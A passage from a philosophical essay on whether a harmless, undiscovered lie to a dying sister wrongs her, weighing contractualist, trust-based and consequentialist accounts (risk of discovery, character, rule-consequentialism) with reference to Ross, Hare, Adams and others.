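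Healey describes how this works for consent. You have an interest in being able to decide, by giving or refusing permission, whether someone's act wrongs you. A social convention of property serves that interest by making it wrong to enter your house without your permission. The nap is wrong under the convention, and the convention is good for you even on the afternoon when the nap leaves you no worse off. A similar account of lying would say that Mara has an interest in it being wrong for Tom to lie to her unless she releases him, as players release one another when they play Cheat. A convention against lying serves that interest, and Tom breaks the convention.

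Healey objects that this explains very little. Suppose Sally says you wrong a man on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because he has an interest in your not singing it. Her explanation fails unless she shows how your singing could make his life go worse. Healey thinks Owens is in Sally's position. We need a reason to believe that people's lives go better when a convention makes harmless trespass wrong, apart from what the convention does for their privacy and security. Without one, the normative interest is only a "placeholder" for the explanation we wanted. Likewise, saying that Mara has an interest in Tom's lie wronging her does little to explain why it wrongs her.

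The other objection is that Owens's account implies too many wrongs. On his account, a surgeon who operates on a patient without consent would commit a bare wronging as well as a wrong against the patient's ordinary interest in controlling what happens to his body. Owens distinguishes consenting to an operation from choosing it, where choosing it means intending it to go ahead. A patient who freely consented to the operation but didn't choose it could then complain that the surgeon had wronged him, but Healey thinks the patient would plainly be mistaken. Healey also finds it hard to believe that the basic wrong of rape depends on a social convention, as it must if it is a bare wronging.

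These last two points are weaker when applied to lies. Clients who lose their savings to a dishonest adviser often resent the lying as well as the loss, so it doesn't seem strange to count two wrongs. And since words have their meanings by convention, it isn't absurd for the wrong of lying to depend partly on convention too. The comparison with Sally is the serious objection, and nothing special about lying helps answer it.

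### What people may expect of each other

Healey thinks the mistake comes earlier, in assuming that an act wrongs someone only if it sets back their interests. That assumption is already a kind of consequentialism about wronging, and a non-consequentialist needn't accept it. Healey's example of a theory that can do without it is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. Rahul Kumar adds that these principles determine what people may legitimately expect of one another, and that we wrong people when we fail to meet those expectations.

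Interests matter here because they justify what you may expect of others. Because of your interest in privacy, you could reasonably reject a principle that allowed people to use your bed whenever they liked. You may therefore expect them to keep out, and the intruder violates that expectation whether or not he harms your privacy or any other interest this time.

Mara has a reason to reject a principle that allows people to lie whenever they have good reason to think the lie will stay hidden and do no harm. If everybody knew that people followed this principle, she would learn nothing by asking Tom about the novel, because he would say he had read it whether or not he had. The principle would make answers worthless in just those cases where the answerer might want to be kind. In the equal version, Tom has almost no reason to favor the principle, since an honest answer leaves neither of them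 worse off. The ten-unit version is less clear, because some people would want others to comfort them on their deathbeds even with lies, and they might reasonably prefer a more permissive principle.

A consequentialist will ask why Tom should respect the expectation when none of the interests behind it is at stake. People often put the same question to rule-consequentialists. A contractualist can answer that Mara's claim on Tom doesn't lapse whenever he can see that ignoring it would be harmless, and that this is part of what it means to have a claim. Healey argues only that there is room for a theory of this kind, not that it is true. That shows that harmless wronging isn't a contradiction, but it won't persuade a consequentialist who doesn't already believe in claims like Mara's.

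Seana Shiffrin argues in *Speech Matters* (2014) that lying is wrong because it misuses the means by which people tell one another what they think. We depend on those means because we can't look into one another's minds. Stokke reports that Shiffrin rejects the common view that lying is wrong because it is manipulative, on the ground that people can lie without trying to deceive anyone. In Stokke's example, Alan asks his employer, Burt, for a cigarette break, and Burt says there is no time, although each knows that the other knows there is plenty. Burt can't be trying to deceive Alan, but he is still lying.

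Shiffrin's approach suits Tom's case in that Mara can learn whether he read the manuscript only by asking him. The approach also doesn't require her to act on his answer, or even to believe it. But it needs to explain more fully why the lie wrongs Mara in particular, if Tom misuses something that everyone shares. Perhaps it is enough that she is the person he was talking to.

The wrong in such a lie is easier to explain if it is a betrayal of trust, and Collin O'Neil connects lying with trust. Mara trusted Tom to tell her the truth, and he used her trust to make her believe something false. Consequentialists count the loss of trust, but Mara still trusts Tom as much as before. People can betray someone's trust without losing it, as when an affair is never discovered. The idea also fits the sense that lying to a sister is worse than lying to a stranger on a train. But it applies only if Mara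 really wants to know the truth. A dying woman might ask a question like hers only to hear something kind, and if she and Tom both understood it that way, he would hardly have betrayed her.

### When nothing depends on the answer

Stokke (2016), in *Lies, Harm, and Practical Interests*, is more forgiving about lies like Tom's. On this view, lying isn't wrong in itself, and different lies are wrong for different reasons. The reason may be harm, the intention to deceive, or the violation of someone's right. Stokke argues that how much harm the truth would have to do before a lie became permissible depends on whether the hearer has a practical interest in the matter.

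A question is of serious practical interest to you if you ought rationally to consider both possible answers in deciding what to do. Whether there is a 3:30 train is such a question for someone planning how to get to a meeting. When a question isn't of serious practical interest to the hearer, preventing a smaller harm is enough to justify lying about it. If a dying woman asks after her son, who was badly hurt in a car accident the day before, Stokke thinks you may tell her that he is happy and healthy, because she has no decision left to make that depends on how he is. You couldn't tell the same lie to a mother who wasn't dying, even though the truth would cause her great pain. Similarly, you may tell a friend that you like her new haircut when you don't, but not if she is about to have her wedding pictures taken and wants her hair to look good in them.

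Mara is in much the same position as the dying woman, so preventing even a small harm would be enough to justify lying to her. But in the equal version an honest answer wouldn't harm her at all, so Tom has nothing to outweigh any reason against lying, however low the threshold is. In the ten-unit version he gives Mara some extra pleasure, but Stokke's principle is about preventing harm and doesn't settle whether a small pleasure could also justify a lie.

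The principle also doesn't imply that a lie is innocent whenever nothing practical depends on it. Stokke allows that people may have a right to know who their parents are even if they have no practical interest in knowing, and that lying to them about it may then be impermissible. Practical interests affect how easily harm can outweigh the reasons against a lie, but they aren't the source of those reasons. In Tom's case, the obvious candidate for such a reason is that he deceives Mara. The accounts based on autonomy and trust try to explain what is wrong with deceiving her.

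Critics of consequentialism should still take the case of the dying woman seriously. Many people think the lie about her son is permissible, or even kind. If they also condemn Tom, it must be because the truth would have hurt her terribly and wouldn't have hurt Mara. Critics therefore have good reason to rely on the equal version, where the lie achieves nothing that honesty wouldn't have.

### Whether a utilitarian can say that Tom wronged Mara

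A utilitarian might find some reason to condemn Tom's lie to Mara, such as its effect on his character. But if the lie is wrong only because it makes him more likely to lie to other people later, those people seem to have more to complain about than Mara does.

In *What the Utilitarian Cannot Think*, Nelson (2015) argues that this problem is general. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, camera crews went to JFK airport to film people waiting for the plane. One woman arrived, learned that her daughter's flight had gone down, and collapsed on the floor, screaming. The crews fought to get shots of her, and CNN showed the footage almost immediately. Nelson grants that a utilitarian can condemn the filming because it caused pain, showed bad character and may well have made things worse overall. But Nelson argues that a utilitarian can't say the crews wronged her.

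When we wrong someone, we think we owe that person an apology. If the crews did wrong only by failing to produce as much happiness as they could have, it isn't clear whom they should apologise to, because everyone's happiness counts toward the total. Nelson argues that, on the utilitarian view, anyone who thinks the crews owe the mother in particular an apology makes the same mistake as a student with a D average who blames only one of many teachers. Nelson uses Michael Thompson's terms to say that a utilitarian can judge that someone did wrong, but not that one person wronged another.

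A utilitarian might reply that the crews wronged her because she lost more than anyone else. Nelson answers that she was already suffering so much that the filming can hardly have made a noticeable difference. He then changes the story so that she dies of a heart attack on the spot. She is too distraught to notice the cameras, and once dead she can't suffer from the broadcast. Nelson thinks the crews still wrong her. This version is very close to Mara's case, since the woman never knows what the crews did and it causes her no pain.

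The best utilitarian answer is in *The Right Wrong-Makers* (Chappell 2020), which distinguishes the general test that all wrong acts meet from the particular features that make an individual act wrong. If I kick Joe in the shins for no reason, my act meets the utilitarian test for wrongness because it fails to maximise value, but what makes it wrong is that it hurts Joe. Kicking his other shin instead would make no moral difference, but kicking Jane instead would, because I would then have wronged someone else. So Joe himself belongs in the explanation of why the act is wrong, and this is what it takes for me to have wronged him.

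Chappell points out that we already read Ross in this way. Ross tests an act by whether it fits the balance of all our prima facie duties, but nobody thinks that a follower of Ross should object to kicking Joe only because it upsets the balance. The earlier *Wronging for Utilitarians* adds that if you delete fidelity, gratitude and the like from Ross's list, and give equal weight to the remaining duties to help people and not harm them, you are more or less left with utilitarianism. So if Ross can say that you wrong Bob when you break your duty not to harm him, a utilitarian can say so too.

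This is a fair answer to the claim that utilitarians have no concept of wronging, but it doesn't cover Mara, because Tom's lie doesn't hurt her. A utilitarian could try to explain wronging in terms of disregard instead of harm, and say that the camera crews wronged the dying mother by caring too little about her interests, even though nothing they did could hurt her any more. But Tom doesn't disregard Mara's interests. He thinks about what would please her, and he is right that the lie won't harm her.

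Non-consequentialists can also have trouble explaining how such a lie wrongs its victim. Nelson concedes in a note that one of Kant's formulas, which tests whether everyone could act on your principle, makes wrongdoing sound like an offence against your own rational nature rather than against your victim. Korsgaard avoids this by starting from the person whose decision the liar takes away. Ross avoids it through the duty of fidelity, which Tom owes to Mara because he gave his undertaking to her. Utilitarians delete fidelity from Ross's list of duties, so a utilitarian who wants to say that Tom wronged Mara has to argue that the lie was bad for her after all.

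## The reply from the risk of discovery and the loss of trust

Tom couldn't have known that Mara would die without learning the truth. She might have asked him how he liked the ending, or found the manuscript still tied with her own string. A consequentialist who judges acts by their expected value can therefore reject premise 1, that the lie leaves nobody worse off, because the chance of discovery counts against the lie even if it is never discovered.

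### What the risk costs

Let G be the gain from the lie compared with an honest answer, p the chance that the hearer discovers it, L the loss if she does, and t any other damage the lie does to trust. Then:

net expected value = G − pL − t

Honesty scores zero, so an act-consequentialist who goes by expected value will favour the lie only when the result is above zero.

In the ten-unit version, G is 10. Suppose Mara would lose 400 units if she found out, because the discovery would spoil her last weeks with her brother and make her doubt other kind things he has told her. Suppose also that t is 0. The lie then breaks even when 400p equals 10, so p is 2.5%, or one in forty.

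| Chance that Mara finds out | Expected loss | Net expected value of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | −10 |
| 2.5% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the equal version the lie gains nothing, so honesty is the better choice if p is above zero, even if it is only one in a million. This gives the consequentialist a quick answer. But the critic can again restore the tie by adding a little pleasure to the lie's outcome. If p is 0.1%, 0.4 units are enough, and few people who condemned the lie before will change their minds because of that extra pleasure.

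### How likely discovery is

Defenders of this reply may add that liars underestimate their chances of getting caught, but psychological evidence suggests the opposite, at least for immediate detection. In the experiments described in *The illusion of transparency* (1998), liars overestimated how easily other people could detect their lies. The researchers explain this by saying that people start from their own vivid sense of what they are feeling and don't allow enough for others' lack of it. Most people also rate their ability to lie as average or low, according to *Lying about money and game points by men and women*, although many of their lies go unnoticed.

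But most of the risk may come later. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) point out that catching a lie often takes time and either objective evidence or information from a third party. So the string round the manuscript is a greater risk to Tom than a blush. A liar could worry too much about their face and too little about details like the string, and the evidence on blushing and similar signs wouldn't reveal that mistake.

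Ten Brinke and colleagues also note that indirect tests suggest people may pick up on deception without being aware of it. If so, Mara might feel a little less at ease with Tom without ever concluding that he had lied. That damage would be part of t, which can be above zero even when nobody discovers the lie. The critic also has to stipulate that this doesn't happen.

Liars may also misjudge the gain. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, describes the philosopher Sissela Bok's view that people planning a lie easily convince themselves it is for a good cause, while its victims seldom agree it was justified. If Tom puts the gain at 10 when it is really 4, the break-even chance falls from 2.5% to 1%.

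One lie may also need others to support it. Mara might ask which character Tom liked best, and then why. If each answer has an independent 0.5% chance of giving him away, the risk from one answer is well below the break-even point, but the combined risk from six is nearly 3%, which is above it. L grows too, because Mara would now discover six lies.

Small chances of very large losses also matter. P. S. Atiyah, a legal scholar whom Liberman quotes, discussed this with promises. Breaking one can start a chain reaction, as when someone fails to repay a loan and then has bad credit for years. Atiyah grants that the risk is usually very small, but thinks we shouldn't take it "unless the gain manifestly outweighs the dangers". In the formula, a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a million units subtracts 10, which would wipe out Tom's gain.

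An expected value calculation requires only that the gain outweigh the dangers. Atiyah's stronger demand, that it do so manifestly, makes sense as a margin for error, since nobody can estimate such small chances well. But it is hard to see how Tom's lie could lead to a million-unit disaster, and honest answers can start chain reactions too. After an honest answer, Mara might brood over Tom's neglect of her novel and quarrel with him. Ross observed that almost any act will in time do good or evil to many people in ways we know nothing about. Remote disasters therefore count against lying only if lies are more likely than honest answers to cause them.

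### What one breach does to public confidence

How much to count for damage to general trust was a main point of dispute between Ross and Pickard-Cambridge. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, Ross sets out Pickard-Cambridge's list of four evils of breaking a promise:

1. The promisee loses the promised benefit.
2. The promisee is disappointed.
3. The promiser loses reputation, and with it some power to cooperate with others and do good.
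4. Society loses some of its confidence that people will keep their promises.

Keeping the promise produces four matching goods.

With lying, the last three evils on the list normally depend on somebody finding out. Tom's hidden lie leaves only the first, which here is the loss of a true answer.

Pickard-Cambridge (1932), in *Two Problems About Duty (III.)*, put more weight on the promisee's feelings. As Ross reports the argument, keeping a promise worth 1,000 units can be better than doing something else worth 1,002, if keeping it adds more than one unit of gratification and breaking it causes more than one unit of disappointment. This consideration favours the liar when the lie is undetected, because Tom's lie gratifies Mara and she is never disappointed.

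Ross and Pickard-Cambridge disagreed most sharply about the fourth evil, the weakening of general confidence. Ross had suspected in 1930 that utilitarians greatly exaggerate how much a single broken promise weakens it. Pickard-Cambridge replied that we should ask instead what would happen if people stopped thinking such breaches wrong and could break promises openly without disgrace. He predicted that "imitators would pour in as thickly as applicants for the dole" and that within six months nobody would be able to get credit.

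Ross answered that this confuses the effects of breaking one promise with the effects of everybody also condoning the breach. He agreed that it would be disastrous if people generally condoned promise-breaking, and that a utilitarian therefore has good reason to want the public to condemn it. But a utilitarian has to judge each act by its own probable consequences, and one breach seldom makes people much more likely to condone others. It may even make them less likely to. Ross thought that Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914 had strengthened impartial observers' belief that states should keep treaties. Pickard-Cambridge had also mentioned what happens in places where murder goes unchecked, and Ross replied that this is an argument against the state's condoning murder, not against committing a particular murder.

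Ross seems clearly right, and his answer is even stronger for secret lies, because nobody can imitate or condone a lie they have never heard of. Pickard-Cambridge could still say that an act is wrong when generally permitting such acts would be disastrous, but that would move him towards rule-consequentialism, which is a different theory.

Ewing returned to the problem two decades later in *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?*. He imagines a man who argues that he shouldn't pay income tax, because the money matters to him and the state would never notice it was missing. Telling the man that he would set a bad example doesn't help, because he could evade the tax secretly. Ewing adds that a bad example does harm largely because people think the act wrong, so using that harm to show that the act is wrong would be circular.

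Ewing still thinks the man should pay, and suggests that evasion is unfair to those who do. Fullinwider finds a similar thought in Bok, who regards the liar as a free rider. A lie works only because most people tell the truth, and the liar benefits from that practice without doing their share to support it. This gives Tom a reason not to lie even if he is certain to get away with it. But his lie doesn't reduce anyone else's benefit from the practice, so the reason is one of fairness. A consequentialist can use it only by counting unfairness as a bad result in itself. The reason also isn't specific to Mara, because Tom is being unfair to everyone who tells the truth.

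### Most real lies

The reply still supports a strong presumption against lying in ordinary life. Real lies usually concern something the hearer will act on, other people often know the facts, and the liar may have to keep the story up for years. When the stakes are high and the chances are hard to judge, a consequentialist has good reason not to trust a private calculation that favours lying. Atiyah says that on utilitarian grounds the rule that people should keep promises becomes "almost conclusive" in a wide range of cases, because we so often can't tell what would be best. Henry Sidgwick, whom Liberman also quotes, thought that in ordinary cases hardly any advantage could make up for the harm of breaking a definite engagement. Both points largely apply to serious lies as well.

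In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, Ross doubts that he is any stricter about promises in practice than a utilitarian is likely to be. He wants to show that promises bind us "on quite a different ground", so a utilitarian who agrees with him about most real lies has not answered his objection.

### Better liars and more trusting hearers

Suppose Tom has a brother who lies badly. Mara would have a 5% chance of catching the brother in the lie, but a 0.1% chance of catching Tom. With the figures in the table, the brother ought to tell the truth and Tom ought to lie. If Tom also lied badly, he could lower his chance of being caught by reading the first and last chapters before his visit. Most people would think this preparation made the lie worse, if it made any moral difference, but on the risk account it removes most of the reason against lying.

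The chance of discovery also depends on the hearer. It is low if she trusts the speaker completely, has a failing memory, or knows nobody else she could ask. The risk of discovery therefore gives the least protection to people who are least able to protect themselves. A consequentialist can answer that such people often have more to lose, so L is larger where p is smaller. That is true of many pensioners with dishonest advisers, but it isn't true of Mara. The consequentialist might also say that a skilled liar is a dangerous sort of person to be, but that reply is about character rather than the risk that this lie will be discovered.

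When p and t are both zero, there is no expected harm to weigh against the gain. The objection doesn't depend on p being exactly zero, though consequentialists may rightly insist that no actual liar is entitled to assume it is. At 0.1% the lie is still 9.6 units better than honesty, so an act-consequentialist who uses expected value has to say that Tom was required to tell it. Anyone who thinks he shouldn't have lied will find this nearly as hard to accept as the same conclusion when p is zero.

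### A gamble that came off

If rightness depends on actual consequences, the risk of discovery is irrelevant once Mara has died without finding out. The lie would have been worth 10 − 400 = −390 units if she had found out, but it was worth 10 because she didn't. Tom therefore did the right thing, even if the chance of discovery was 5% when he spoke and the risk was unreasonable. A consequentialist can add that he was lucky and deserves blame for his recklessness, but can't say that he should have told the truth.

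Ross can't object simply to making rightness depend on luck, because in 1930 he himself held that the right act is the one we would see to be our duty if we knew everything, and he accepted that doing it is partly a matter of luck. He differs from the consequentialist in holding that a lie breaks an undertaking however it turns out, so there is always a reason against it.

Using expected value avoids this difficulty, but it still gives the wrong kind of explanation. Suppose Mara shows Tom one of her paintings, and he gives an honest opinion that will please her by 10 units but has some chance of upsetting her by 400. On this view, if the chance is more than 2.5%, he should have kept quiet for the same reason that he shouldn't have lied about the novel, which is that he was reckless with her feelings. Yet the lie seems to give her a complaint that the honest opinion doesn't. If she learned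 that he had never read the novel, she would hardly complain that he had taken too big a chance on her finding out.

### Whether taking the risk wrongs Mara

A consequentialist might answer that imposing a risk on someone already wrongs them. In Bowen's *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (2022), a woman goes into her sleeping housemate's room and plays Russian roulette with her. The gun doesn't fire, the housemate sleeps on, and the woman never does it again. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her. Rowe says that Beth wrongs Adam on a number of plausible accounts.

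If that is right, Tom may have wronged Mara by exposing her to a chance of being badly hurt, even though she never was. But the consequentialist needs to explain why the risk matters when no injury follows. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, points out that a victim's distress on learning of a risk can't explain this, because imposing the risk was wrong before the victim learned of it.

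The easiest answer for a consequentialist would be that being at risk is itself a harm. Bowen gives several reasons to doubt this. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and one person has a 50% chance of receiving it while another has a 25% chance. If the risks themselves do 50 and 25 units of harm, and both people then receive the shock, the first has suffered 150 units and the second 125. But they seem equally badly off. One could say that the shock's 100 units include the harm of the risk, so that each person suffers 100 in total. But then the shock adds only 50 units of harm for the first person and 75 for the second, although it was the same shock.

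A similar problem arises in Tom's case. His calculation already subtracts 0.4 units for a 0.1% chance of losing 400. A consequentialist who subtracts another 0.4 because being at risk is a harm counts the same danger twice, and the lie still has a net benefit of 9.2 units.

The answer also depends on what makes a life go badly. A hedonist can't count a risk as bad for someone if nobody feels it and the feared outcome never happens. Someone who thinks frustrated desires are bad for us could say that people want not to be at risk. Bowen replies that we want this mainly because we don't want to be harmed, and that frustrating a desire of that kind isn't bad for us in itself. If you want snow only so that you can ski, and you don't ski, the snow did you no good. John Oberdiek instead connects risk with autonomy. A trap laid in your path takes away the option of walking there, even if you never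 try to. But the sleeping housemate isn't choosing anything, and Tom's lie doesn't take away any option that Mara might have chosen.

Bowen concludes that harmfulness can't be what makes risk morally important. An act-consequentialist could then say that the woman with the gun wronged her housemate without harming her, but that would mean accepting harmless wronging, which is what the critic was arguing for. Chappell's account of wronging offers a way around this, because someone who plays Russian roulette with a housemate for fun gives too little weight to the housemate's interests. The account would also condemn Tom if he had ignored a 5% risk. At 0.1%, though, he can weigh Mara's interests fairly and still find that the lie is better for her.

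The two people also risk causing different kinds of harm. A bullet would injure the housemate whatever she believed. Tom risks Mara learning that he lied to her, and much of her hurt would come from believing that he had wronged her. This is close to the circle that Ewing noticed in the argument from bad examples. A consequentialist can avoid it by treating her hurt as a psychological fact that counts whether or not her belief is true. But if her belief would be true, then Tom wronged her by lying, even if there was never any chance that she would find out.

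## The reply from character, habits and rules

Nobody will ever discover Tom's lie, but Tom knows he told it, and he will go on talking to other people after Mara's death. Mill thought that lying also harms the liar. He held that few things we can do are more useful than cultivating "a sensitive feeling on the subject of veracity", and few are more harmful than weakening it. Someone who lies to get past an awkward moment gains a little but weakens a feeling on which a great deal depends.

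Mill did allow some lies. For instance, you may deny bad news to someone dangerously ill if nothing else will spare them a great evil they don't deserve. But he wanted people to recognise such exceptions openly and, if possible, define their limits, so that they wouldn't spread. Tom can't appeal to this exception, because an honest answer would have done Mara no great harm.

Taken as a claim about Tom, Mill's remark only adds another bad consequence to the lie. Later consequentialists have taken the thought further. They ask which habits, motives or rules have the best consequences, and then consider Tom's lie in light of the answer.

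### One hundred temptations to lie

Suppose someone faces 100 temptations to lie. Ten are like Tom's in the ten-unit version, so each of those lies would do 10 units more good than honesty. The other 90 lies would do more harm than good. A person who decides case by case tells the ten useful lies and gains 100 units, but also mistakenly tells 20 of the harmful ones, losing 15 units each time, for a net loss of 200. Someone who never lies forgoes the 100 units but ends at zero.

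| Policy | Useful lies told | Harmful lies told | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decide case by case, with 20 mistakes | 10 | 20 | −200 |
| Decide case by case, with 6 mistakes | 10 | 6 | +10 |
| Decide case by case, with no mistakes | 10 | 0 | +100 |

With seven mistakes, the case-by-case liar has a net loss of 5 units. To do better than the person who never lies, they have to resist at least 84 of the 90 harmful lies.

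The figures are invented, but Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, gives a reason to expect many mistakes. People under pressure "cook" their moral thinking to suit themselves. It is very easy to believe that a lie which gets you out of trouble does you a lot of good and others little harm, when an impartial observer would see that the indirect harms are much greater than the gains. Hare thinks we have firm moral dispositions partly to protect us from this.

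Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, you consider everything about a situation and look for a judgement you could accept whichever person's place you occupied. Hare argues that this leads to the same judgements as act-utilitarianism. At the intuitive level, you rely on fairly simple principles backed by strong feelings. An "archangel", with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, would need only critical thinking. A "prole", a name Hare takes from Orwell, can't think critically at all and has to get principles from other people. We all resemble both to some degree. For Hare, the right act is the one the archangel would choose, but most of us will come closer to it by training ourselves to be honest than by trying to think like archangels without the time or ability.

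The principles have to be simple because people must learn them and apply them to new situations. Hare compares someone without such principles to a driver who has forgotten everything about driving and must work out, at each moment, what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

Hare's account also explains why people feel guilty about lies they think they ought to tell. Hare imagines hiding a young woman in a trunk to get her through the Berlin Wall. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies and feels guilty, though he is quite sure he ought to lie. Hare thinks he would be a morally worse man if he didn't feel that way. This is a good answer to Korsgaard's argument that a consequentialist has to dismiss such guilt as irrational, because the guilt comes from a disposition that people have every reason to want. But few people would think Hare owes the guards an apology, so the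 account doesn't explain why Tom seems to owe one to Mara.

Hare thinks opponents of utilitarianism misuse unusual examples. They pick a rare case in which a sound principle gives a bad result, and then treat our reluctance to break the principle as evidence against utilitarianism. Suppose that seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%. It would be a similar mistake to stop wearing one because you keep imagining a crash in which it traps you in a burning car. Tom's lie is a rare case, and people brought up to be honest will dislike it whether or not it is wrong.

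Yet a belt that traps someone in a burning car does make things worse, and a driver who knew about the fire in advance should have left it off. In the same way, an archangel in Tom's place would tell the lie. The hundred temptations show that "never lie" is the better policy for people who make mistakes, but not that any of the ten useful lies was wrong by the act-consequentialist's criterion.

### Good motives and wrong acts

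The same gap between a policy and a single act appears when we judge motives. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) describes an art lover called Jack on his first visit to the cathedral at Chartres. Jack meant to stay for the morning, but he is so excited that he stays all day. He will miss his dinner, have trouble finding a bed, and drive for hours at night, which he hates. He even looks at some carvings on the choir screen that he doesn't enjoy much, though he knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped them and left.

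By act-utilitarian standards Jack acts wrongly. But if he had cared less about seeing everything and more about getting the best results, he would probably have enjoyed the whole visit much less, and lost more than he loses by staying too long. His motives are the most useful ones for him to have, even though they lead him to do several wrong things.

Jack's enjoyment of the cathedral comes from the enthusiasm that also makes him look at the choir screen, not from looking at it. Similarly, an honest character might do Tom and everyone around him a great deal of good over the years, but one truthful answer to Mara wouldn't have caused that good, so an act-consequentialist can't count the loss of it as a bad consequence of the lie.

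Someone might object that a truthful answer is just part of being an honest person, and that we shouldn't judge it separately. Adams considers a similar argument about Jack, based on the fact that nobody says a man was right to jump from a burning building but wrong to break his leg when he landed. Adams replies that once you have jumped, you can't choose not to hit the ground, whereas Jack can still choose to walk away from the choir screen. Tom could also have given either answer, whatever habits he had formed.

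Adams then describes "conscience utilitarianism", which would condemn more lies. It holds that we have a duty to do something if and only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. That conscience wouldn't trouble us over every small loss of utility, because that much earnestness would spoil a lot of innocent pleasure. But it would object to shoplifting from a dime store and to telling "inconsequential lies", even when they do only slight harm. Tom's lie doesn't do even slight harm, and Adams leaves open whether the most useful conscience would object to lies that maximise utility. It might, since a conscience that allowed the ten useful lies among the hundred temptations would probably allow some harmful ones too. Adams isn't inclined to accept any purely utilitarian theory of motives.

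### John and the statue

In 2011 Alastair Norcross, an act-utilitarian, used the difference between good character and right action to explain why people approve of keeping useless promises. In the case as Liberman describes it, John promises his dying grandfather to return a statue to the abandoned temple the grandfather stole it from years ago. On the way, a merchant offers John a moderate sum for the statue, which is worth little. By stipulation, selling it would maximise utility. Norcross grants that we wouldn't blame John for refusing, and might even think he should refuse.

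One of Norcross's explanations is that someone properly committed to keeping promises would find it psychologically hard to break this one. Perhaps we approve of what the refusal shows about John and mistake this for approval of the refusal itself. Norcross's other explanation is that John's general commitment to keeping his promises does more good than a weaker one would. If he had been able to sell the statue, he would have been less committed and might have done less good in the long run.

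On either explanation, John still does the wrong thing when he returns the statue. Liberman points out that the critic disputes exactly this, so the explanations can't refute the example. She allows that utilitarians could justify his keeping this promise if he could keep his promises in general only by having a habit too strong to let him break this one. But she doubts that this is true in every case.

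Applied to Tom, Norcross's explanations suggest that we would admire a brother who admitted he had never read the novel, and that we distrust Tom for finding it so easy to lie. But nothing in the story indicates that he found it easy. Even if he hesitated and blushed, many people would still think he shouldn't have lied.

### What the lie does to Tom

The consequentialist could go back to Mill's simpler claim, that the lie does harm by making Tom less honest. With the figures above, the lie to Mara gains 10 units and a harmful lie loses 15. The lie to Mara has negative expected value only if there is more than a two-in-three chance that it leads Tom to tell one extra harmful lie. That probability seems too high for a kind lie to a sister, though it may be more plausible if Tom hasn't lied for years.

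In any case, it is already part of the story that Tom's habits won't change. If that seems hard to believe, we can suppose that Tom is dying too and that these are his last words, so he has no later conduct for the lie to corrupt.

Ross thought that the argument from character also has its explanation backwards. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, he grants that B, who secretly breaks his promise about the dying man's property, will probably weaken his own feeling for promises and become more likely to break useful ones. But Pickard-Cambridge held that the duty to keep promises always gives way to the duty to do the most good. On that view, Ross argues, when breaking a promise would do more good, keeping it harms B's character more than breaking it would. Yet according to Ross, people worry about what such a breach would do to their character because "we consider the act itself detestable".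 If he is right, the reply assumes the wrongness that it was supposed to explain.

The charge succeeds against anyone who says the lie makes Tom a morally worse man, unless they have another reason for thinking the lie was wrong. It is less effective against a causal argument that doesn't assume harmless lies are wrong. Someone who has quit smoking may refuse a single cigarette, even though it would do almost no harm, because smoking it would make the next one harder to refuse. Tom could avoid harmless lies for the same reason. People don't have separate habits of avoiding harmful lies and avoiding harmless ones, so telling harmless lies may weaken the only habit they have.

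But the causal claim doesn't explain how the lie wrongs Mara. Suppose an evening of poker would weaken Tom's honesty exactly as much as the lie does. The argument from character would then count as heavily against playing poker with Mara as against the lie, yet Tom wouldn't wrong her by playing.

### Blaming someone for the right act

A consequentialist can accept these objections and still explain why people condemn Tom. Blaming someone is an act with its own consequences. Adams notes that Sidgwick held that we should praise good acts and blame bad ones only as far as doing so is useful. It may therefore be useful to praise John for a wrong act and to blame Tom for a right one. Other people can seldom tell whether a lie was one of the ten useful ones, and if they generally excused lies that the liar thought harmless, they would excuse far too many.

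The explanation can even cover the belief that Tom wronged Mara in particular. A useful conscience would probably make liars feel that they owed something to the person they had deceived, because that feeling leads them to own up and repair any damage. Tom has nothing to repair, but he would have the feeling anyway, because it doesn't depend on whether the lie did harm. This seems to be the best explanation an act-consequentialist can give by appealing to character. But it implies that the belief is false, so anyone who relies on it has to reject premise 4.

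Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could think about their own honesty in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes Williams's objection that moral dispositions are ways of seeing a situation, not a "black-box mechanism" for producing good outcomes. On his view, you can't see a situation that way while regarding the disposition as a mere means. Tom would have to see Mara as someone he mustn't deceive while thinking of his reluctance as a useful tool that happens to give the wrong result here.

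Hare answered that a commander in battle can think about tactical details, the overall aim of victory and the principles he learned in training, all at the same time. According to the encyclopedia, this fits rules of thumb, which people drop as soon as they stop being useful. But Hare insisted that moral principles are different, because decent people feel compunction when they break them, even with good reason.

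In *Consequentialism and commitment*, Norcross (1997) is more hopeful, and argues that a reflective consequentialist can be genuinely committed to people and principles without self-deception. Liberman reports that in 2011 Norcross still saw some tension between believing that one act is required and being committed to another. Norcross suggested giving up the idea that consequentialism requires anything, and saying only that some acts are morally better than others. Tom would then have had no duty to lie for the sake of ten units, but the lie would still have been the better act, and the fact that it was a lie would still not have counted against it. Williams's objection, if it is sound, shows that act-consequentialism is hard to live by, but not that it is false.

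### A code for everyone

Rule-consequentialists don't need to separate blame from wrongness here, because they can say that Tom's lie was wrong. Driver (2002) sets out the best-known version of their view in *Ideal Code, Real World*, a review of Brad Hooker's book of the same name. Hooker asks which moral code would have the highest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it, where value means people's well-being and gains to the worst off count for somewhat more. Acts are wrong when that code prohibits them, and only then. To internalise a rule is to make it part of one's character, not merely to know it. The calculation of expected value includes all the burdens of getting people to internalise the code.

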